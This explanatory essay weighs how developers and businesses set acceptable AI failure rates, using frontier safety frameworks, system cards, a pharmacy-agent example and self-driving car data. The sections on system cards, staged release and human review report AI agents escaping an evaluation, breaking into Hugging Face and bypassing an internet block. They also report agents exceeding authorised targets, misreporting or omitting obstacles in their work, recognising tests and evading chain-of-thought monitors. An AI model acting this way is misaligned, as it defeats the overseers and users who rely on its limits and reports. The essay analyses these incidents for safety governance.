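A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released them with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The remaining risk depends on how often those safeguards fail,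 which a capability threshold does not specify.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the research group SaferAI looked for such figures in twelve developers' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practices found in the group would score 54%.

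Scores were especially low for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Some frameworks specify how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve combines severity with a probability. A policy that specifies only severity does not distinguish between a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The first averages 100 deaths a year, and the second averages one death every thousand years.

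The frameworks also don't set measurable limits for safeguards, and no developer scored above 10% on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) should succeed less than 1% of the time.

These scores assess written policies, not whether companies follow them or whether the processes they describe work. A careful company therefore scores badly if its policy is vague, and a company can score well on detailed promises that it breaks. The team calls its own benchmark aspirational, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other raters disagree about the ranking. Meta, for example, got 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the ranking because anyone can check whether a policy states a probability.

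Developers can also change a threshold after seeing the results. Grok 4, an xAI model, exceeded the cyber thresholds in the company's draft framework, and the final version, released in August 2025, omitted them. Even a fixed threshold can distort testing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic saw this problem in its own policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached it.

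### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk is* the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. Using it is reasonable for a single decision, because if five other models already give out the same dangerous instructions, withholding a sixth prevents little harm.

According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that allowed them to judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

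When developers judge each release against the existing risk, the total can keep growing because every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and every developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If each release adds the full tenth, the chance rises to 1.1% after the first release, 2.6% after ten and nearly 11% after 25. Every release would comply with the rule, and nobody would notice the total increase unless someone kept comparing the risk with the original 1%.

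Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how competition can affect an absolute limit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix.

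According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic reasons that the total risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. He also accepts that people had understandably come to see the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

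The argument is good if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but any developer can believe that about itself. If all of them adopted the same rule and the race stayed close, none would have to pause, however high the risk became. The new policy provides for risk reports and external review, and Anthropic (2026) gives transparency and accountability as aims of the rewrite. Better reporting may show outsiders how much risk the company is taking, but it does not set a limit on it.

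### Failure rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, false statements, disobeyed restrictions and deceptive reports to users, among other failures. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights one failure rate. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

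OpenAI based the test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Passing such a test is encouraging, but developers work hardest on the failure that has just embarrassed them, so success there may not carry over to other situations. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without production safeguards, the protections around a released model, but does not say in the same comparison whether GPT-6 Astra did too. How much a 0% failure rate shows also depends on the number of attempts. By the rule of three, 100 attempts without a failure would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%.

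The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It ran simulations in which a model could attack a software supplier outside its task, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reports the rates in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

| Failure counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
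|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI's test) | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (UK institute's test) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests measure different behaviour, so both results can be right. But a deployer who saw only the first would conclude that the newer model stays within its limits, while one who saw only the second would conclude that it has become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, a broader claim than either test can support. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also argues that several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment seem unjustified.

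OpenAI presents the 0% as an improvement on an earlier model but does not name a rate that would have stopped the release. The GPT-6.2 card makes similar comparisons. In the passages that thezvi quotes, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both had also become easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. The passages give the direction of each change but not how large a change OpenAI would have tolerated.

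Using the previous model as the standard has the same weakness as marginal risk, since a series of small declines can add up to a large one. The tests may also become less informative from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). These results are a good reason not to treat equal scores as proof of equal safety. thezvi goes further and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, which may be too strong because nobody knows how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

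### A small rate among 800 million users

A low percentage can still mean many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this comes to 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably.

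These 1.2 million people are exposed to possible failures, meaning bad replies such as those that encourage suicide or self-harm or do not point the person to help. OpenAI tested an updated version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders judged 91% of the replies compliant, compared with 77% for the previous version.

If 9% of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply, that would be 108,000 people a week. The true figure is probably much lower, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. But even a failure rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent in a system card, would mean 1,200 people a week. These figures don't show how many of them would be harmed, or how many people ChatGPT's good replies help. OpenAI compared the new model with older ones but did not say how many bad replies a week would be too many.

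### Staged release and withdrawal

Developers can reduce the consequences of a mistaken decision by releasing a model in stages. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it would first offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, then extend access for defensive work. If something goes wrong early, fewer people have the model and the developer can still withdraw it.

A developer learns little about rare failures from a small first stage. If 1,000 testers each complete ten tasks without a problem, the model could still fail 300 times a day once it handles a million tasks daily. Invited testers also use a model differently from people who want to misuse it, so failures that come from misuse may not appear until general release.

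In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done.

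The published accounts do not give the rate at which the model exceeded its authority, or the rate that would have been acceptable for release. Setting an acceptable rate is difficult partly because OpenAI was trying to reduce two kinds of failure at once. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that Jain said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within permitted limits. An agent that stops to ask permission more often will leave more work unfinished, so the overall failure rate could fall while unauthorised actions became more common.

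OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is good evidence that its release standard can stop a launch, since the company gave up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of how high that standard is. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users, yet GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to omit known obstacles from such reports. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether it met the same standard or OpenAI lowered the standard.

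### What businesses weigh

The best evidence on how businesses make this decision comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. The main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so many percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

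When asked why they had deployed agents, 80% of these teams cited productivity and 72% cited fewer hours of human work, while only 12% cited reducing risk. Interviewed teams commonly measured success by how long a task took from start to finish. They also considered the cost of running even the best models negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agents saved.

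Errors were harder to measure. Only 39% of survey respondents compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on different groups of users. One team's agents prepare requests for insurers to approve patients' treatment, and with agents like these there may be no sign of a mistake until money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Because the savings appear immediately and before the errors, an early calculation tends to make the agent look better than it is.

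The calculation itself is simple. An agent breaks even when the labour it saves on each task equals the cost of the extra errors it makes. If an error costs the same whoever makes it, the highest failure rate at which the agent is worth using is

$$p_{\text{agent}} = p_{\text{staff}} + \frac{\text{saving per task}}{\text{cost per error}}$$

Suppose the pharmacy chain saves $1.90 per renewal by using its agent, and a wrong renewal costs it $500 on average in staff time, refunds and claims. Its pharmacists get 3 in 10,000 renewals wrong. The chain would then break even on the agent if it got 41 in 10,000 wrong, nearly 14 times the pharmacists' rate. At that rate, the agent would injure 410 customers a year, 41 of them fatally.

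The result depends heavily on who pays for the harm. Suppose a non-fatal injury does $50,000 of harm and a death $10 million. Every 1,000 wrong renewals cause nine non-fatal injuries and one death, which adds an average of $10,450 per wrong renewal. If the chain had to pay that as well, the agent would break even at a failure rate of about 4.7 in 10,000. The dollar figures are invented, like the rest of the example, but any business that doesn't bear the full cost of its errors will find a higher failure rate acceptable. Vendor contracts partly determine how much of that cost it bears.

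Some businesses start from a service target instead. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) popularised the *error budget*, the number of failures a target allows. A target of 99.99% correct renewals gives the pharmacy chain a budget of 1,000 wrong renewals a year. If a bad update caused 800 of them in February, the chain would have 200 left for the rest of the year and might freeze further updates until the agent had proved stable.

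An error budget improves on most of the methods frontier developers use because it sets a numerical limit in advance and attaches a consequence to exceeding it. But engineers designed the method for online services, where a typical failure is a page that doesn't load and the user can try again. If a pharmacy chain's budget counts a misspelt label and a fatal overdose as one failure each, it gives the chain no reason to prevent the overdose first. Separate budgets for minor and serious errors would help, although few companies would want to write down how many deaths they would accept.

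### Human review as a safeguard

Many deployers accept an agent's failure rate because they expect a person to catch its mistakes. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Some interviewed teams restricted their agents to reading data or suggesting changes that an engineer had to approve.

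These figures probably describe careful teams. The researchers found many of the participants through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, the case studies came mainly from the Americas, and the survey closed in October 2025. The researchers warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also did not measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

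Experiments on that question are discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%. The wrong suggestions made the radiologists worse at work they could otherwise do. Pharmacists might do better, because checking a dose involves less judgement than reading a scan.

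Reviewers also have to watch for errors they rarely see. A pharmacist who checks 200 of the agent's renewals a day will see a wrong one about once every 50 working days. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect may be weaker among trained staff, but it suggests that reviewers miss a larger share of the agent's errors as the agent improves.

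If pharmacists catch 90% of the agent's errors, its failure rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 100,000 after their review. If they catch only 46%, it falls to about 1 in 18,500. A chain that assumed 90% when the true figure was 46% would have more than five times as many wrong renewals as it expected. It could measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the pharmacists caught, provided it made sure none of those orders reached a customer.

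Checking every output is also expensive. At two minutes each, 10 million renewals would take about 333,000 hours a year, much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. Two of the teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues therefore have a second language model score its confidence in each output. People check the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample lets such a team find errors in outputs that the second model scored highly.

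Review is also less useful when an agent describes its work misleadingly, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary won't see an obstacle that the summary leaves out. A problem can also continue after it is detected. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. The pharmacy agent would handle nearly 2,900 renewals in that time.

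### The case against naming a number

Deployers have a serious argument for not publishing an acceptable failure rate. There is no record of AI-enabled pandemics from which to calculate a probability, so any figure would depend on guesses about attackers, safeguards and future models. A company that announced a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could give the public false confidence. Some companies make a version of this argument in their frameworks. Google DeepMind sets no risk acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds (misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) because it considers those thresholds exploratory. Cohere leaves out the risk that a model might copy itself and spread because it considers research into the likelihood of this still immature.

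Ziosi and colleagues support part of this defence. They find no stable scientific consensus on many of the risks, and they attribute this to the speed of technical change. Stelling and colleagues concede that flexible wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. But a developer that releases a model has accepted whatever risk remains, even if it never names a level. If it doesn't say how much risk it has accepted, outsiders have little to argue with and may not notice if it accepts more next time. The developer could give a range and explain the guesses behind it, which would be less misleading than a single figure.

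The defence is also much weaker for failures that deployers already count. OpenAI already tests how often a model exceeds its authority and publishes the result, so it could set a limit before the test and report whether the model met it, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A business is often in an even better position to set a limit. The pharmacy chain can decide what error rate would make it switch the agent off, then have pharmacists check a sample of renewals and count the wrong ones, even if it can't put a defensible price on a death.

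## Is safer than a human safe enough?

A deployer that can't justify its own acceptable failure rate could require the machine to do no worse than the people who do the job now. The pharmacy agent would pass easily, since it makes a third as many mistakes as the pharmacists. The longest debate over this rule is about self-driving cars, which also have the best data, so they make a good test case.

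*Positive risk balance* is the requirement that a machine cause no more harm overall than the humans it replaces. The phrase goes back to Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 that included engineers, philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's second rule is that regulators should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. Its third is that risks technology can't avoid are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the balance is positive.

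These rules set a minimum. The commission also wanted cars to drive defensively and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. It wrote only that introducing automated driving "may be" mandated, but some summaries overstate this. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists as a key finding that automated driving is an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

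### The argument from total harm

The case for treating a positive risk balance as enough has two premises:

1. The machine causes less harm in total than the people it would replace.
2. Less harm in total is better.

Supporters conclude that deployers should use the machine and regulators should let them. Their argument is strongest when it includes the lives lost by waiting. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

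RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in the study:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Their weaker safety record before then does little harm because few people own one, and by the time they are common they are as safe as the cars in the late scenario. The late launch leads to 520,000 more deaths, mainly because people take decades to replace their cars and start doing so 20 years later.

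The result depends on assumptions that users supply and the model cannot predict or check: how much driving will grow, how quickly people will adopt automated cars, and how quickly both automated and human-driven cars will improve (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Waiting comes close to breaking even only if automated cars improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves consider implausible.

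The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to doing that. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, less than a hundredth of 1% of the distance Americans drive in a year. By the company's figures, they already have over 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This weakens the case for selling cars that are only 10% better than human drivers so that they can improve, though it is not a reason to keep driverless cars off the road.

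A 10% threshold would also be hard to enforce, because confirming so small a reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. RAND concedes that there is no accepted method for measuring when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra thinks the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a cautious start would. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles and says this did not influence the report.

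### Which humans?

Showing that a machine causes less harm than a human takes more than comparing two rates. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, explain why in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They imagine someone comparing a new automated car, driven in fair weather on empty city streets, with the average human driver. That driver's car is 12 years old, and the average includes driving in snow, at twilight, on dangerous rural roads and sometimes while drunk.

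A fair comparison between automated cars and human drivers has to match the driving conditions. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. Suppose human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion miles on the safest roads, 25 on the most dangerous and 12 on average. An automated car that used only the safest roads and caused 8 deaths per billion miles would have a death rate a third below the human average, but 60% above that of human drivers on the same roads.

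Drunk drivers push up the average crash rate, so a car that only matches the average is more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Deaths would fall if drunk drivers switched to such cars, but rise if mostly sober drivers did. The right baseline for predicting harm is therefore the driving that the car will replace, which isn't always known in advance.

Vehicle age affects comparisons with human drivers because newer cars have better safety equipment. Koopman and Widen use the term *risk subsidy* for a case in which a safety feature makes a car safer and an automation feature makes it more dangerous, but the car still looks safer overall. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance in the existing fleet and 80 in new cars with automatic emergency braking, while a computer driving the same new cars has 90. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the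 existing fleet, even though the computer has 12.5% more crashes than human drivers in the same cars.

There is some evidence that comparisons with the whole vehicle fleet have credited driving software with safety gains that came from the brakes. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall, who estimated that early adopters of one driving automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than off. That feature needed constant human supervision, so the result is weak evidence about cars with no driver.

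### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes the largest set of results for driverless cars, covering Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo plots its confidence intervals but doesn't print the figures. Readers can approximate them from the crash counts by treating crashes as independent and the human benchmark as exact.

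| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The benchmark addresses several of the problems that Koopman and Widen describe. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below Phoenix's.

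People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash count on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The human benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But sober, attentive drivers would have to be more than five times safer than the average to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

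Newer vehicles don't explain much of the gap either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for humans driving the latest generation of cars. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

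Most of this work comes from Waymo or its partners, including the insurance study, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led. Outsiders can still check much of it, because a federal order requires Waymo to report its crashes and the company publishes its data. Its methods have also been peer reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes, and a later one of 56.7 million miles, which found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The advantage has held from 7 million miles to 271 million, so it is unlikely to be luck.

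Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over 271 million miles, and Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. The serious-injury category includes deaths, but it omits crashes for which Waymo hasn't yet obtained a police report. In the company's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations can include only the dangers their designers know about.

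The record also can't rule out rare common-cause failures. Koopman and Widen give the example of a power cut that disables traffic signals and confuses hundreds of cars at once. The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software, so they are better evidence about Waymo's past development than about its next update.

Total harm also depends on what the rides replace. A Waymo mile that replaces a mile of human driving prevents 82% of the injury crashes expected from a human driver, while a mile that nobody would otherwise have driven adds 18% of that expected number. These new miles include empty trips between passengers and rides by people who would have taken the bus. The service therefore reduces injury crashes overall unless it adds more than about four and a half new miles for every mile it replaces. Waymo could stay well below that limit, but a car only 10% safer than a human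 would not reduce injury crashes overall if it added one new mile for every nine it replaced.

### A comparison by random assignment

Medical researchers can avoid many of these problems by assigning patients to groups at random. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, as is usual. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

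Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, report that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more harm, because some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. A better measure is how many cancers appear between screenings, which suggests that the screening missed them. In results that *The Lancet* published in 2026, that rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

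Randomisation gave the two groups similar women, clinics and equipment, so the control group could serve as the human baseline. But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It supports having radiologists work with AI in this way, and provides little evidence about whether the software could safely work alone.

### Who bears the harm that remains

Koopman and Widen offer two hypothetical cases in which a machine reduces total harm but many people would still object. In one, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Koopman and Widen accept that such neat patterns are unlikely. The cases are useful because they raise different objections, which have different answers.

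*Risk transfer* occurs when a machine lowers the total risk but raises the risk for some group. If US road deaths fell by half but all the victims were children at school buses, more than 19,000 of these children would die each year, so they would be in far more danger than they are now. Koopman and Widen also quote Goodall's less extreme example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Although 900 fewer people die, pedestrians are worse off, and they never chose to use the car.

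Risk can also become concentrated without anyone's risk rising. The pharmacy example shows the difference. Suppose all 1,000 of the agent's wrong renewals now go to the 5,000 customers with kidney disease, and that these cause the same ten injuries a year. Whether the agent has transferred risk to them depends on whom the pharmacists used to injure:

| Injuries in one year | Pharmacists, if errors are spread evenly | Pharmacists, if kidney patients were already at high risk | AI agent |
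|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 kidney patients | 0.3 | 20 | 10 |
| 495,000 other customers | 29.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 |

If the pharmacists' errors were spread evenly across all patients, the agent raises a kidney patient's yearly risk of injury from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 500, and kidney patients have a strong complaint about being worse off. If the pharmacists were already injuring 20 kidney patients a year, the agent halves that group's risk, even though everyone it injures is a kidney patient. Kidney patients can then fairly ask the chain to do more for them, but going back to the pharmacists would raise their risk.

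The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggested when reducing total harm justifies harm to particular people. It reasoned that programming a car to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash could be justifiable if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, because the programming would then have been in the interest even of those who later became victims. It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

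The commission didn't apply this reasoning to licensing, but it fits the pharmacy well. If the agent's errors could affect any customer, everyone would have had good reason to prefer it, including the ten people it injured. Kidney patients have no such reason if the agent multiplies their risk by more than 30. Someone who judges by total injuries can reply that keeping the pharmacists would injure about 20 more people a year, and that those people matter just as much. This is a serious reply that further testing of the agent couldn't answer.

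Here, though, the chain can use both pharmacists and the agent. Kidney patients account for 100,000 of its 10 million renewals. If pharmacists handled those and the agent handled the rest, the pharmacists would make about 30 mistakes a year and injure someone roughly once every three years. Total injuries would fall from ten a year to 0.3. Using the agent for everyone seemed to minimise total harm only because the comparison left out this third option. A deployer will find such options only if it breaks its failure rate down by group.

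Waymo's results show no sign that risk has shifted to people outside vehicles. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The published comparison doesn't break them down by age or disability, so it can't rule out a shift to a smaller group. Crash counts also miss some harms, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Eleven were near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Nobody has definitively shown that these incidents injured anyone.

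### Negligence and blame

The stop-sign case raises a different objection, which would hold even if the deaths were spread evenly across the population. *Negligence* means failing to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen describe a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps, as the manufacturer invited him to. A human driver who ran the light and killed someone would probably be negligent, and 40 years of perfect driving would be no defence. Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver should get no more credit for its average safety record than a person would.

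One reason to treat negligent failures separately is that they are often easy to prevent. Tesla, for example, recalled a system in the US that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Such a car should be compared with the same car programmed to stop, rather than with human drivers, because the manufacturer could make that change. Someone who cares only about total harm should want the change too, though they might keep the cars on the road until it was ready.

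The other reason is that the victim has been wronged as well as harmed. The pedestrian was entitled to expect cars to stop at a red light, and the lives the system saved elsewhere don't cancel that. It is less clear whether this should keep a safer system off the road. A city could allow the cars, forbid them to run red lights and hold the manufacturer liable when they do, which would respect the pedestrian's claim and still save the other lives.

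A third problem is public anger. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that people will judge robotaxis crash by crash, asking whether they would have avoided each one. He imagines robotaxis that cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 40, all in horrific crashes that no human driver would have caused. He is probably right that the public would struggle to accept this, and Cruise's troubles after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian support his prediction. But outrage alone is a poor reason to reject the cars, since rejecting them would mean 39,960 more deaths a year. It makes more sense to expect the outrage and plan for it, as Kalra's worry about a backlash also suggests.

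Counting only at-fault crashes can make a company's self-driving cars look safer than they are. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet of robotaxis that brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, so the company could report a perfect record. They therefore want self-driving cars to have lower rates than human drivers of both at-fault crashes and crashes overall.

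Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes its figures more convincing. They don't match the hypothetical fleet, since injuries in front-to-rear crashes were 48% below the human benchmark, but the reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Tailgating may explain this, or Waymo's cars may brake in ways that surprise the people behind them. Waymo could change how its cars brake, regardless of who is legally at fault.

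### Several minimum conditions instead of one total

Koopman calls a positive risk balance "table stakes", the minimum needed to join the game. With Widen, he proposes six conditions that an automated car should meet together:

- It causes less harm than human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions.
- It transfers as little risk as possible, and none overall to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
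- It almost never drives negligently, and it copes well with other people's mistakes.
- Its developer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- No single behaviour poses an unreasonable risk.
- Its developer deals with ethical concerns, including transparency, accountability and the temptation to blame a test driver or owner for the system's faults.

A car can't make up for failing one condition by doing very well on another. A car that halves deaths still fails if it transfers risk to children, and so does one that obeys every traffic law but kills more people than human drivers do. The condition about standards is meant to give regulators some reason to trust the cars before they have driven enough miles to measure deaths.

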